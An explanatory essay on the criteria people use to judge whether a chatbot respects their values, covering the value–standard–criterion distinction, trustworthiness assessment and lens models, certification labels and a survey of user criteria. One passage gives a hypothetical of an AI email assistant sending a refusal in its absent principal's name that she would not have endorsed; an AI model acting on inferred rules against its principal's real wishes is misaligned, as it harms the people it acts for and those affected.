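# The criteria people use to judge whether a conversational AI respects their values

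## Values, standards and criteria: what the terms mean

Conversational AI systems, or chatbots, are computer programs that hold a dialogue in ordinary language. Users judge both whether the answers are correct and whether the system treats them acceptably, for instance whether it keeps their information private or treats them as well as it treats anyone else. Researchers in two fields study how people make these judgments: human–computer interaction, which looks at how people use technology, and AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems act in keeping with human intentions or values. Researchers in both fields talk about values, standards and preferences, but they do not always mean the same things by these terms.

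Suppose a woman has felt her heart skip beats for a week. She is not ready to tell her husband or her doctor, so she asks a chatbot. It asks for her age, her medicines and any heart disease in her family. She answers every question, and it advises her to make an appointment. Later she wonders whether it respected her privacy.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about her heart. She cares about deciding who knows about her body, which is a *value*, something a person holds important across situations and uses as a guide. She would care just as much if an employer sent her a medical form. The relevant *standard* is privacy, a broad normative heading under which she and a regulator could both file a complaint. To apply that standard, she needs a specific test, called a *criterion*. *Bridging the Knowledge Gap* (Benk, Wettstein and colleagues, 2025) draws 68 criteria from interviews with chatbot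 users, including one that amounts to whether the company shares or sells the user's data. She cannot look inside the company, so she relies on *cues*, pieces of evidence that a user can observe, such as the privacy notice, a certification label or an advertisement for heart monitors the next morning. A *preference* is a choice of one option over another in a given case. If the chatbot offered her a general reply and one fitted to her medicines, she might choose the fitted one and hand over the data it required, while still caring just as much about who knows.

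People who share a standard can still apply different criteria. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, imagine Alice and Bob, who agree that a system should be fair. Alice means that it should treat everyone equally, whatever their attributes. Bob has never spelled out what he means, but he assumes that people who contribute more should receive more. They could accept the same fairness guideline but disagree about whether a system meets it.

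The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Benk and colleagues call criteria "individual standards" and the broad headings "high-level standards", though they sometimes call the headings values. In *Basic Human Values*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz works in a tradition that treats values themselves as the criteria people use to evaluate actions, people and events. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) sorts people's free-text wishes using a coding scheme that lists privacy as a value under self-direction. Privacy can be both something a person cares about and a heading in a guideline, so the distinction between values and standards is partly a matter of labeling. The distinction between criteria and the other two matters more, because only a criterion is specific enough for a system to pass or fail.

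### Values and preferences

Much of the technical work on alignment runs values and preferences together. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers, 85 of them in full, and found that authors used "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably for whatever an AI system should align with. They propose a hierarchy instead. Values sit at the top, the most general and abstract level. A goal is what a value turns into in a particular context. Preferences are priorities among options and outcomes, and they rest on the goals and values above them. (They can also be priorities among the goals and values themselves.)

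For the woman with the palpitations, the value is control over who knows. Her goal that evening is to find out whether she is in danger without anyone in her life hearing of it, and her preference is for the fitted reply over the general one. It is easy enough to move down the hierarchy from her value to her preference, but harder to infer the value from the preference, because someone who does not care about privacy and just wants the more useful answer would prefer the same reply. McKinlay and colleagues make a similar point about goals, that the values behind a goal may not be obvious from the goal itself.

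An example in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) shows what goes wrong when a system has only the lower levels to work from. An AI assistant is handling a thesis supervisor's email while she is away, and a student asks for an extension after a family emergency. The assistant has all her precedents. She values consistency and has refused such requests before, so it sends a polite refusal in her name and cites her rules. She would have granted this request, because in a case this severe care for the student outweighs the rule.

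*Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024) lists the philosopher Iason Gabriel's more general reasons for not aiming AI at the preferences that behaviour reveals. People prefer some things that harm them. They also have preferences about how other people should behave, and it isn't obvious that an AI system should satisfy those. Finally, preferences adapt to circumstances, so someone with few options may come to want little, which makes her preferences a poor guide to what she deserves.

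Preferences have the advantage that people can supply them. McKinlay and colleagues report that people struggle to express their values outside concrete examples. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024) describes values as often clear when stated but fuzzy when applied, so even a person who can name a value may not know what it requires in a given case. Choosing between two answers on a screen spares people that difficulty. Hegemann and colleagues treat preferences as evidence about values and not a substitute for them, which seems right, but it is uncertain how good that evidence is. McKinlay and colleagues describe an experiment by Siebert and colleagues in which a system estimated how users ranked their values. Adding the users' choices to the reasons they gave improved the estimate only a little.

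Most of the papers that McKinlay and colleagues reviewed take their theory of values from Schwartz. He identifies ten basic values that people in all cultures recognise and arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. Openness to change is opposite conservation, and concern for others (self-transcendence) is opposite self-enhancement (Schwartz, 2022). *Refining the theory of basic individual values*, by Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, later divided the circle into 19 values instead of ten. Chatbot studies such as Yun and colleagues' *AI and My Values* (2026) use the accompanying questionnaire as a baseline for what participants care about.

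In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that Schwartz's fixed, universal list leaves out how much values depend on place and situation. Their main criticism is that most alignment research has no theory of values at all. They started from four heavily cited papers on training AI systems with human feedback, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept the 94 that treated value alignment as a central concern. Two annotators assessed each paper using a list of 13 questions. Of the 94 papers, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a proxy for values, and only 9% treated values as principles. Most (91%) named no particular group of people whose values the system should follow.

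The typical procedure in these papers explains much of this. A language model produces two answers to the same prompt, a rater picks the better one, and the developers train the model toward the kind of answer that wins. The procedure works without anyone saying what a value is. The rater is sometimes another language model, and where people did the rating, there were usually fewer than a hundred. Smart and colleagues quote the OpenAI researchers who trained GPT-3 this way as admitting that the preferences were those of "mostly our labelers and researchers".

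The annotators agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value, but Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was only 0.22. Kappa tends to be low when nearly all the answers fall on one side, as they did here, so it probably understates the quality of the annotation. Even so, "79%" is safer read as "most". The finding on preferences is more reliable, with 86% agreement and a kappa of 0.47.

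The 82% is not a reliable estimate for alignment research as a whole, because all four starting papers concern learning from human feedback, and papers that cite them were always likely to discuss preferences. McKinlay and colleagues searched a general database and found the same blurring of terms, which suggests that it is not limited to this sample, although only one person coded their papers and their search stopped in November 2023. They also found that most of their papers drew on Schwartz's theory, whereas Smart and colleagues found that most of theirs gave no account of values. This difference is probably because McKinlay and colleagues included only papers that tried to define value alignment.

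### Criteria from above and criteria from users

Developers who do not base their criteria on an account of what users value can draw on existing sets. The best known is "helpful, honest and harmless", which researchers at Anthropic put forward in 2021. Smart and colleagues found it throughout their sample, sometimes as a stated principle and sometimes only because a paper had used Anthropic's data for training or testing. Official ethics guidelines are another source. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (2022), by Jakesch and colleagues, lists the headings that such guidelines commonly use: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (doing no harm), accountability, privacy, beneficence, freedom and autonomy, trust, and dignity. For their public survey, Jakesch and colleagues had to add explanations, since people may not see how such abstract words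 apply to AI, and they dropped "trust" as too general.

Philosophers have tried to derive criteria from the nature of conversation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2022), in *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence*, start from Paul Grice's maxims for cooperative talk and add ideals for particular domains, such as science and democratic debate. They argue that the right test depends on the kind of utterance. "It's raining" is true or false, but "Seek out therapy immediately", from a medical advice app, is neither. They would judge that advice by whether it is a sound means to an end the listener has reason to pursue. The chatbot's advice to the woman to make an appointment is the same kind of utterance. So even a criterion derived from pure theory can't be applied without knowing something about the user.

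The main argument for setting criteria from above is that users cannot see enough. The woman does not know who can open the stored conversation, or which kinds of error the developers worked hardest to prevent. Benk and colleagues found that users knew most about privacy and data but were largely uncertain about accountability and audits, and someone who has never heard of an audit will not ask for one. It also seems unfair to make users responsible for checking a system they have no means to check.

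ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary from the two main international standards bodies, defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". By that definition, developers who do not know what users expect cannot tell whether a system is trustworthy, however carefully engineers have tested it. Benk and colleagues cite evidence that users understand and rank standards differently from what developers might expect. A note to the definition explains that "verifiable" means measurable and open to demonstration by objective evidence, which is work for specialists. The definition therefore supports asking users what they expect and having specialists check whether the system meets those expectations. Benk and colleagues likewise offer their user criteria as a complement to the experts' lists.

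In practice, studies mix the two sources more than the labels suggest. Benk and colleagues describe their approach as bottom-up, yet they took 13 standards from the literature and asked interviewees for criteria under each, so worries that fitted none of the 13 were less likely to come up. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* begins with people's own words, but coders then follow strict instructions to assign them to categories that researchers drew up. If a respondent wants AI "to make life easier for everyone", the coder records a wish for usefulness but not for equality, because "for everyone" is too little evidence.

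*Elicitation* is any procedure for getting people to state or reveal their criteria, and the procedure affects which criteria they give. People's criteria can also change as they see more of a system's outputs, which researchers call *criteria drift*. For both reasons, a list of criteria needs *validation*, which means testing whether the list, or a questionnaire based on it, captures what its makers say it captures.

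### Perceived and actual alignment

Hegemann and colleagues define *perceived value alignment* as the extent to which a person, after interacting with an AI system and observing its behaviour, sees its values, goals and preferences as matching their own. They built a questionnaire, the Perceived Value Alignment Scale, to measure it. People can perceive alignment that isn't there or miss alignment that is. The woman might be content because the chatbot made her log in and displayed a reassuring notice, while the company passed her questions to advertisers. Or she might have found its questions about her medicines prying, although the company kept nothing.

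Schlicker and colleagues, whose trustworthiness assessment model describes how people form such judgements, point out that users who overrate a system become less vigilant, while users who underrate it disregard sound output. Overrating the chatbot could lead her to tell it still more next time, and underrating it could lead her to ignore good advice about her heart.

Users' perceptions of alignment matter even if they are often mistaken, because users can't see a system's internal objectives and so decide what to disclose and whether to follow its advice based on how its behavior looks to them. Actual alignment also matters, because a company that sells a user's data harms her even if she never finds out. A high trust score doesn't establish that a system is aligned. As Hegemann and colleagues argue, a user can trust a system to do its task well while it pursues outcomes she would not endorse.

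A system's actual trustworthiness can differ from person to person, however. Schlicker and colleagues distinguish a system's characteristics, which are the same for everyone, from its actual trustworthiness, which is how well those characteristics match a particular person's standards. In their example, two people want an AI system to classify skin cancers with 90% accuracy. The system is 95% accurate on light skin and 80% accurate on dark skin, so it meets the standard for the person with light skin but not for the person with dark skin, whatever either of them believes.

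The same holds for *misalignment*, which means that an AI system's conduct conflicts with a value. The term is incomplete unless the writer states who is judging the conduct, for example a user or a researcher. A researcher who compared the assistant's email with the supervisor's earlier refusals would have found nothing wrong with the email.

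## How a user gets from what they see to a verdict

The woman with the palpitations has to infer from cues whether the chatbot respected her privacy. The trustworthiness assessment model of Schlicker and colleagues describes that inference. It is a theory they assembled from earlier research and did not test in an experiment. Its core comes from the psychology of how people judge one another. Nobody can see extraversion directly, so observers infer it from cues such as talkativeness and colorful clothes. Schlicker and colleagues propose that people judge AI systems in much the same way.

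### Filling in the list

In the model, a user's criteria form a checklist of requirements. The user looks for cues and interprets them, then ticks the requirements she thinks the system meets, crosses out those she thinks it doesn't, and leaves blank any she can't judge. Her completed list is the system's perceived trustworthiness. Its actual trustworthiness is how someone who knew everything about the system would fill in the same list. Her assessment is accurate to the extent that the two lists match.

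Suppose the woman wants a chatbot that sends her to a doctor when she needs one, asks only for what it has to know, and keeps her questions from advertisers. It told her to make an appointment, so she decides that it met the first criterion. She decides that it met the second too, because the medicines it asked about were relevant. She has no evidence about the third and should leave it undecided. If she saw an advertisement for heart monitors the next morning, she would be tempted to conclude that the chatbot had shared her questions, but the advertiser might have picked up a search she made in another tab.

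Criteria also affect which cues people look for. In an example from Schlicker and colleagues, Alice cares about data privacy and so reads the terms and conditions, while Bob cares less and accepts them unread. They also define fairness differently. Alice takes it to mean equality, and Bob takes it to mean equity, or reward for contribution. If a chatbot gave paying subscribers fuller answers than other users, Alice would judge it unfair, while Bob might judge it fair if he counts payment as a contribution. Both verdicts could be accurate because they rest on different definitions of fairness.

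The model may apply to more than trust. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025), which compares how students and employees see their university's chatbot and ChatGPT, extends it to other perceptions, such as how private a chatbot seems and how often it seems to hallucinate (present false statements as fact). This is plausible because the steps from cue to verdict are not specific to trust.

### What an accurate verdict requires

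Schlicker and colleagues take four conditions for accuracy from the psychologist David Funder, who proposed them in 1995 for judgments of personality. The first is *relevance*, which means that a cue has to correlate with what the user wants to know. A system's results on a task are a much more relevant cue to its ability than the popularity of its brand. People often trust humanlike systems more, but a humanlike manner may be no cue to ability at all, since a developer can give any system a friendly voice.

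A relevant cue must also be *available*. The quality of the training data might reveal a lot about a chatbot, but users usually can't access that data. Users must then *detect* the cue. They may overlook a description of the training data if the company puts it behind a faint link, and hurry, mood and divided attention also make people miss cues. Finally, users must *utilize* the cue, which means interpreting it correctly and giving it the right weight.

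Utilization goes wrong in some well-documented ways. According to research that Schlicker and colleagues cite, a few personal experiences with a system sway laypeople more than the results of large-scale testing, and an early error counts against a system more than the same error later. Beliefs about the source also affect people's judgments. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, 2024) reports two preregistered studies with 2,280 participants. According to the University of Würzburg's summary, participants rated medical advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they believed an AI was involved, even if they thought a doctor had used the AI as an aid. They were also less willing to follow it. The ratings don't show whether participants were wrong to mark the advice down, because that depends on whether AI advice really is worse.

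Users can also detect a cue without changing their verdict. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel*, Mao, Shi and Jia (2026) randomly assigned 270 American Reddit users to see an AI assistant that displayed either one function or three, with or without a brief rationale. People who saw three functions perceived the assistant as more versatile. No other main effect survived correction for testing six outcomes, and the rationale did not reliably make the assistant seem more intelligent. Participants who thought the assistant versatile tended to think it intelligent, and those who thought it intelligent tended to rate its ability, integrity and benevolence higher. But the researchers measured all these perceptions at the same time, so a generally favorable impression could explain these correlations. With roughly 135 people in each group compared, the experiment could also have missed small effects.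 Evidence of this kind is still scarce, and *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two AI ethics conferences, calls for more attention to how users detect and use cues.

A user can do everything required of her and still be wrong. Schlicker and colleagues distinguish an *accurate* assessment, which matches the facts, from a *justified* one, which makes proper use of the cues the user had. If the user reads the privacy notice carefully, finds a promise not to share data and ticks the box, her verdict is justified even if the company breaks its promise. Someone who ticks the same box because she likes the logo may be right by luck. The distinction affects who should fix the problem. Telling the careful reader to calibrate her trust better would be unfair, because she lacked a cue that only the company or an auditor could have supplied.

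### Putting a number on accuracy

Psychologists can measure how well someone's judgments match the facts. The method comes from Egon Brunswik's *lens model* of the 1950s, in which a person sees the world through cues, as if through a lens. Schlicker and colleagues also draw on this model. In 1964, Kenneth Hammond and his co-authors (in two papers) and Ledyard Tucker (in a third) put the lens model into statistical form. Karelaia and Hogarth credit the resulting equation to Tucker in *Determinants of linear judgment* (2007).

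Suppose a researcher asks one user to rate 50 chatbots for privacy, and separately has auditors score what each company actually does with the data. The researcher also records the cues the user could see, such as whether the chatbot requires a log-in and what its privacy notice promises. She then fits two linear regressions on the same cues, one predicting the auditors' scores and the other predicting the user's ratings. (Lens model researchers call the auditors' score the "criterion". It has nothing to do with a user's criteria, so "outcome" is a safer word.) The lens model equation is

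$$r = G\,R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

where:

- $r$ is *achievement*, the correlation between the user's ratings and the outcome.
- $R_e$ is the multiple correlation between the cues and the outcome, or how well the best linear combination of cues predicts what the companies do.
- $R_s$ is the multiple correlation between the cues and the user's ratings, or how consistently she applies her own weighting.
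- $G$ is the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions, or how well her weighting matches the one that best predicts the outcome.
- $C$ is the correlation between the errors of the two regressions. It picks up knowledge that the regressions miss, for instance because she used a cue the researcher never recorded.

If $R_e = 0.8$, $R_s = 0.9$, $G = 0.5$ and $C = 0$, the second term disappears and $r = 0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.36$. The cues are informative and the user is consistent, but she gives weight to the wrong things. Perhaps log-ins impress her and she skims the notices. Perfect consistency would raise her achievement only to 0.40, and perfectly informative cues would raise it only to 0.45 if her weighting stayed the same. With the right weights she would reach 0.72, so she would gain more from learning to read the existing cues than from getting better ones. If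 $R_e$ were 0.2, though, even perfect weighting would get her only to 0.18, and she would need better cues.

The four conditions correspond roughly to the terms of the equation. Relevance and availability limit $R_e$. Detection and utilization affect $G$ and $R_s$, since a user gives no weight in her ratings to a cue she never notices, however well it predicts the outcome.

A $G$ of 0.5 is low by the standards of past research. Karelaia and Hogarth collected 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 individual judgments, and found averages of 0.81 for $G$, 0.79 for $R_e$, 0.80 for $R_s$, 0.55 for $r$ and only 0.05 for $C$. The papers date from 1954 to 2006, so these averages are at best a rough guide to what chatbot users do. The effect of the number of cues does seem likely to carry over. People's weighting matched the task well when they had two or three cues ($G$ averaged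 0.88), but $G$ fell to 0.71 when they had more than three, and chatbot users have far more than three. Karelaia and Hogarth also found that the most effective feedback was information about the task, meaning how the cues relate to the outcome. For chatbot users, that would mean learning which cues predict how a company behaves.

Some of the studies behind these averages found very poor accuracy. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) includes a study in which three pathologists judged the severity of Hodgkin's disease from 193 biopsy slides. The correlation between their judgments and how many months the patients survived was −0.001.

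That study could show that the pathologists were wrong because survival does not depend on anyone's opinion. To apply the equation to chatbots, researchers would need a measure of the AI's conduct that is equally independent of users' opinions. An audit might provide one for data handling, but finding one for fairness is much harder. Since actual trustworthiness is relative to a person's criteria, researchers would also have to score the same chatbot differently for users with different criteria. Lens model researchers have sometimes used a less independent measure. Another study that Kaufmann and colleagues list compared 13 physicians' ratings of heart failure with a single physician's judgment. In such a design, $r$ measures agreement, as it would if researchers compared one user's verdict on a chatbot with other users' verdicts.

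Even with a good outcome measure, $r$ captures only part of accuracy. Correlations ignore overall level, so a user who rated every chatbot two points too high could still have an $r$ of 1. She would be excellent at telling better chatbots from worse ones but would confide too much in all of them. The equation also doesn't show much about how she reaches her ratings. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* criticizes the regression tradition for concentrating on achievement at the expense of the underlying mental process. This matters because Schlicker and colleagues suspect that users do not simply add cues up, and that a single cue, or the order in which cues arrive, may change a verdict a great deal.

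### What users can check, and when

The cues can be more informative for some criteria than for others. Benk and colleagues, reflecting on their interviews and survey, borrow a classification that economists use for goods whose sellers know more than their buyers. Users can check *search* criteria from documents before using a system, but can check *experience* criteria only by using it. They can hardly check *credence* criteria even after using it.

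Anonymity is their example of a search criterion, because a user can look it up in the provider's policies or certifications. Their experience example is a criterion about being informed, which ChatGPT meets with a notice that users see in the interface as they work, warning that it can make mistakes. Their credence example is whether a chatbot presents unbiased and balanced viewpoints. A user who asks about a tax proposal can't tell which arguments the answer left out unless she already knows them. Equal treatment is at least as hard to check, since each user normally sees only her own answers.

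The same criterion can fall into more than one category. A privacy policy lets a user check what the company promises, but not whether it keeps the promise. One of Benk and colleagues' interviewees, a private banker, said "no one can guarantee that" about a company's assurance that it will delete the interviewee's data. Anonymity is therefore a search criterion when a user asks what the policy contains, but a credence criterion when the user asks what happens to the data. Judging from experience has limits too, because a user's own conversations are a small sample, and laypeople give small samples too much weight. A flattering answer may also lead a user to decide wrongly that the AI meets a criterion.

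Benk and colleagues, who call their classification preliminary, suggest that developers could turn some credence criteria into experience criteria. For example, developers could specify when answers may be biased, so that users know when to be on guard. This should work for bias that is visible within one conversation, such as a loaded description of a political party, but not for bias that appears only when someone compares answers given to many people.

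### Certification labels

A user who can't check a criterion herself has to rely on someone who can. For this reason, the banker who doubted the assurances about deletion asked for a certification label. Schlicker and colleagues call such a label a *secondary cue* because it comes from another party's assessment of the system, whereas a *primary cue* comes from the system itself. A colleague's recommendation is also a secondary cue.

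Secondary cues build on one another. A developer tests a system and publishes some of the results. A certifier combines these with results from its own tests and issues a label. A manager sees the label and buys the system for the office, and employees take the purchase as a sign that the system is all right. Information can be lost at every step. If the developer publishes only the system's overall accuracy, the certifier may never learn which kinds of error the system makes.

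The argument for labels is that most people lack the expertise and time to check a system themselves. Benk and colleagues add that a label can shift a user's trust from an unknown company to a third party she recognizes, such as a regulator. In *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a dissertation that includes a study of certification labels, Scharowski (2024) concludes that labels could increase *warranted* trust, meaning trust justified by the system's actual trustworthiness. This is harder to establish than an increase in trust. If people trust labeled systems more, they are evidently using the label as a cue, but the added trust is warranted only if those systems do better on the criteria those people hold.

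Schlicker and colleagues worry that a label can mislead users whose criteria differ from the certifier's. Suppose Alice works for a certifier and labels a system "fair" after confirming that it treats everyone equally. The label is correct by her criterion. Bob sees it and assumes, without checking further, that the system meets his own criterion for fairness, but it doesn't. Schlicker and colleagues cite research that found similar misunderstandings of ecolabels, fair-trade labels and "trusted shops" labels. They also acknowledge that a label can help someone see quickly that a product meets her criteria.

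Schlicker and colleagues hypothesize that people would assess systems more accurately if those who provide secondary cues stated their criteria openly. If so, a label confirming that a company does not sell conversation data would be more useful to the woman than one reading "trustworthy AI", because she could compare it with her own list. They also suggest expiration dates for some cues, such as performance figures, because changes in the system or its surroundings can make old results irrelevant. Neither measure would protect users from deliberate deception, which they illustrate with the fraudulent data in the Volkswagen emissions scandal. A user who relies on a label still has to decide whether to trust the certifier, though that may be easier than deciding whether to trust the chatbot.

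### Why people judge the same system differently

Schlicker, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy enough*, used the model to study how people judged a "virtual doctor", a medical chatbot built on a large language model. They held 51 interviews with 65 people about real interactions with it. Some participants did not trust it at all, others trusted it completely, and many trusted it conditionally.

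The researchers attribute these differences partly to participants' criteria and partly to how they looked for and interpreted cues, as the model would predict. Participants' benchmarks also differed. In an earlier example from Schlicker and colleagues, a novice who wants a system to do better than she would herself might be satisfied with 85% accuracy, while an expert with the same criterion might insist on 95%. Similarly, someone who compares a virtual doctor with a web search will probably be easier to please than someone who compares it with her family doctor. Participants also had "naïve theories", or lay beliefs about the system. Someone who thinks a chatbot looks up its answers in medical textbooks has more reason to trust a confident reply than someone who thinks it is guessing.

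Participants also weighed risks and benefits differently. In the model, this is a separate step after the user has filled in her list. She trusts the system once the ticked part of the list passes a threshold, which is lower for people who are inclined to trust in general. Whether she acts on that trust depends on a second threshold, which rises with the risks and falls with the benefits. Two people with identical lists could therefore behave differently, and so could one person from one question to the next. The woman might trust a chatbot enough to make an appointment on its advice but not enough to stop taking a medicine.

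Participants' assessments also depended crucially on who had helped to develop and test the virtual doctor, which suggests that people want the kind of outside checking that labels are supposed to represent. This does not show that a label would make their verdicts more accurate. The reasons people give in interviews may differ from the reasons that moved them. The researchers also set out to elaborate their own model, so the interviews' fit with the model is weaker support for it than passing a test it could have failed. An experiment could provide such a test, for instance by randomly varying what people learn about outside testing of the same virtual doctor and then comparing their verdicts with its measured performance.

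## The criteria users name when asked

People reach different verdicts on the same chatbot partly because they apply different criteria. The simplest way to identify those criteria is to ask. Benk and colleagues took 13 standards from the literature, interviewed 12 users about how they would tell whether a chatbot meets them, and surveyed 379 people about which standards and criteria mattered most. The interviews produced the 68 criteria mentioned earlier. The survey needs careful reading because the paper is inconsistent in places and some of the preferences it reports are too weak to distinguish from chance.

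### From interviews to a list

Benk and colleagues chose the standards by searching selected articles for principles, values and frameworks that apply to AI. Four researchers merged the results into the 13 standards cited most often in the articles: privacy, safety, security, accountability, transparency, fairness, performance, explainability, robustness, autonomy, auditability, sustainability and user experience.

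All 12 interviewees had used large language models before. Six were students, and the others were a teacher, a social worker, a musician, a private banker, a television producer and a healthcare worker. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes and began with the interviewee's views on the opportunities and challenges of the technology. After a short briefing on its uses and risks, interviewees defined some of the standards in their own words. The interviewer then gave them formal definitions from the literature and asked what key criteria a chatbot would have to meet.

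Each interviewee supplied criteria for only four to six standards, so each standard's criteria came from about four or five people on average. That is enough to show the kinds of test people have in mind, but another five people might well have added more.

The researchers turned the interviews into criteria through qualitative content analysis. They paraphrased each relevant statement, restated it in more general terms, and condensed the results in two rounds into a single set of categories covering all the interviews. For example, the musician said of privacy that "a log-in can help, or an account". A paraphrase might be "having an account makes my data safer", and a more general version "restricted access to user data" (both wordings are illustrations). The final list includes a criterion called "data protection", which Benk and colleagues describe as a log-in that keeps others from sharing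 or accessing the data.

Condensing answers loses information. The musician went on to say that such measures "just" increase trust, because a user can't verify that the company does what it claims. The words "data protection" leave out that doubt, which affects how much a log-in should count.

Other researchers might also have condensed the same remarks differently. Three members of the team coded four interviews each, two members coded one interview together to check consistency, and all four settled disagreements through discussion. They don't report how often independent coders agreed. For comparison, two people independently sorted a sample of free-text answers for *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, and their agreement was only moderate (kappa = 0.49).

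### One criterion under several standards

Each standard ended up with four to eight criteria. Accountability is one of those with four, and user experience has eight. The published paper lists all the criteria for four of the 13 standards and explains many of them.

| Standard | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Privacy | Data handling (does the company share or sell my data?); transparent information about how it stores and uses data; data protection, for example through a log-in; anonymity; user rights |
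| Accountability | Clear responsibilities for users, developers and providers; responsible output, meaning truthful answers; contestability, meaning a human contact through whom to challenge an answer; transparent information about where to find out who is responsible for what |
| Transparency | Information about the developer; information about outputs; information about data handling (how does the company process and store my data?); information about the system, including its training data |
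| Fairness | Equal access; accessibility; plurality of opinion, meaning balanced viewpoints; data curation; content moderation; equal output, meaning the same quality of answer for every user |

Some of these criteria are specific enough for a chatbot to pass or fail, such as whether the company offers a human contact for disputed answers. Others are hardly more specific than the standard they fall under. Whether a chatbot respects "user rights" depends on which rights the user has in mind, and two people could both choose "data curation" while wanting different data removed.

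The fairness criteria are mostly about treating people equally or representing them evenly. None matches Bob's idea that people who contribute more should receive more. Yet Benk and colleagues cite an earlier study of loan decisions in which people preferred a merit-based definition of fairness. Perhaps merit seems irrelevant when a machine is answering questions, or perhaps none of the few people who discussed fairness shared Bob's view.

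The table also lists data handling under both privacy and transparency. Under privacy, the question is whether the company shares or sells the user's data, which concerns the user's control. Under transparency, it is how the company processes and stores the data, which concerns what the user can see and understand. A company could pass either test and fail the other. For example, a company that openly announces that it sells conversations would pass the transparency test but fail the privacy test. Data handling is therefore arguably two separate criteria.

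"Transparent information" appears under even more standards. For privacy, it means information about how data is stored and used; for safety, about how data is processed; for security, about the provider; for accountability, about responsibilities; and for transparency, about the training data. Benk and colleagues conclude that users think they need such information before they can check many of the standards.

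Because of this overlap, the total of 68 probably overstates how many different things users look for. The four standards in the table have 19 entries but only 17 different names. Developers who treated the list as 68 separate requirements would duplicate some work, but merging entries that share a name would hide the difference between selling data and explaining what happens to it.

Some standards also overlap in meaning. The interviewees understood both safety and security mainly as data protection, though their safety criteria also included unbiased output and a design that takes users' values into account. A specialist might use "safety" to mean whether a chatbot tends to give dangerous advice. The woman with the palpitations could therefore call a chatbot unsafe because it leaked her questions, while its developer called it safe because it had sent her to a doctor.

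### How people rated the standards

For the survey, Benk and colleagues recruited 384 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants, and kept 379 after checking for careless answers. Participants were 18 to 76 years old, and 47% were women. Nearly half used language models mainly to get answers to questions. Participants read a formal definition of each of the 13 standards, ranked the standards, and rated the importance of each from 1 to 100.

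Privacy received the highest average rating (87.3), followed by safety (86.6) and security (86.0). Accountability (77.4), fairness (77.0) and performance (75.8) came next, and sustainability came last (61.4).

With 379 participants, each of these averages has a margin of error of about two points. The gap of almost nine points between security and accountability is therefore well established, but the order within the top three isn't, and neither is the order of accountability, fairness and performance. Benk and colleagues also observed that many people rated several standards near the maximum, a ceiling effect that leaves little room for differences to show.

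If survey participants thought of safety and security as the interviewees did, the top three ratings may partly measure a single concern about data. The formal definitions should have reduced this confusion, but people don't always adopt a definition they have just read. Participants also didn't have to prioritize. They could give all 13 standards 100 points, whereas a developer with a limited budget has to choose among them.

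The introduction to Benk and colleagues' paper gives the number of survey participants as 348, but the correct number is almost certainly 379, which appears in the abstract, the methods section, and lead author Benk's personal website. The second part of the survey, in which participants compared pairs of criteria, also supports 379. Dividing 68 criteria among 13 standards produces at least 145 pairs within the same standard. At the reported average of 76 answers per pair, the survey needed at least 11,020 answers. Each participant gave 30, so 348 people would have given only 10,440 answers, while 379 would have given 11,370.

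### Choosing between criteria

In each paired comparison, participants saw two criteria for the same standard and picked the one that mattered more to them. Forced choices avoid the ceiling effect, but 76 answers per pair is a small number. If people are evenly divided, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{76}} \approx 0.11$$

or about 11 percentage points. A result between 39% and 61% is therefore compatible with no preference at all.

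All six comparisons for accountability fall in this range, from 41% to 59%, so Benk and colleagues report no strong preference for any of the four criteria. People may still find some of them more important than others. If 60% of users preferred contestability to clear responsibilities, a survey of this size would miss it more often than not. Some participants may also have been guessing, since the interviewees knew little about accountability. One interviewee, a psychology student, was unsure where to find out how to contest an answer.

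The transparency results are much clearer. 84% of participants chose information about data handling over information about the developer, 81% chose it over information about the system, and 80% chose it over information about outputs. Even allowing for the margin of error, at least 70% favored it in each comparison. Much research on transparency aims to explain why a model gave a particular answer, but these participants were more interested in what happens to their data. Benk and colleagues infer that explanations inside the conversation can't be the main way to show users that a chatbot meets their standards.

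The text and the chart give opposite results for privacy. According to the text, participants thought that data protection through a log-in served their privacy better than transparent information about how the company uses their data. Each cell of the chart gives the percentage who preferred the criterion in the row to the criterion in the column, and the cell for transparent information over data protection appears to read 72.4%, which would mean that most participants preferred transparent information. In the chart, most also preferred it to data handling and anonymity (75% each) and to user rights (68%).

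The privacy chart would agree with the text if it were read column over row. But reading the transparency chart that way would make information about data handling the clear loser, which contradicts the text there. So either the sentence about privacy or the privacy chart is wrong. The sentence is more likely to be wrong, because Benk and colleagues conclude elsewhere that users have strong preferences for transparent information. Until they correct the error, it is safer not to rely on the result. A company deciding whether to spend money on stronger protection or on a clearer privacy notice would make opposite choices depending on whether it followed the sentence or the chart.

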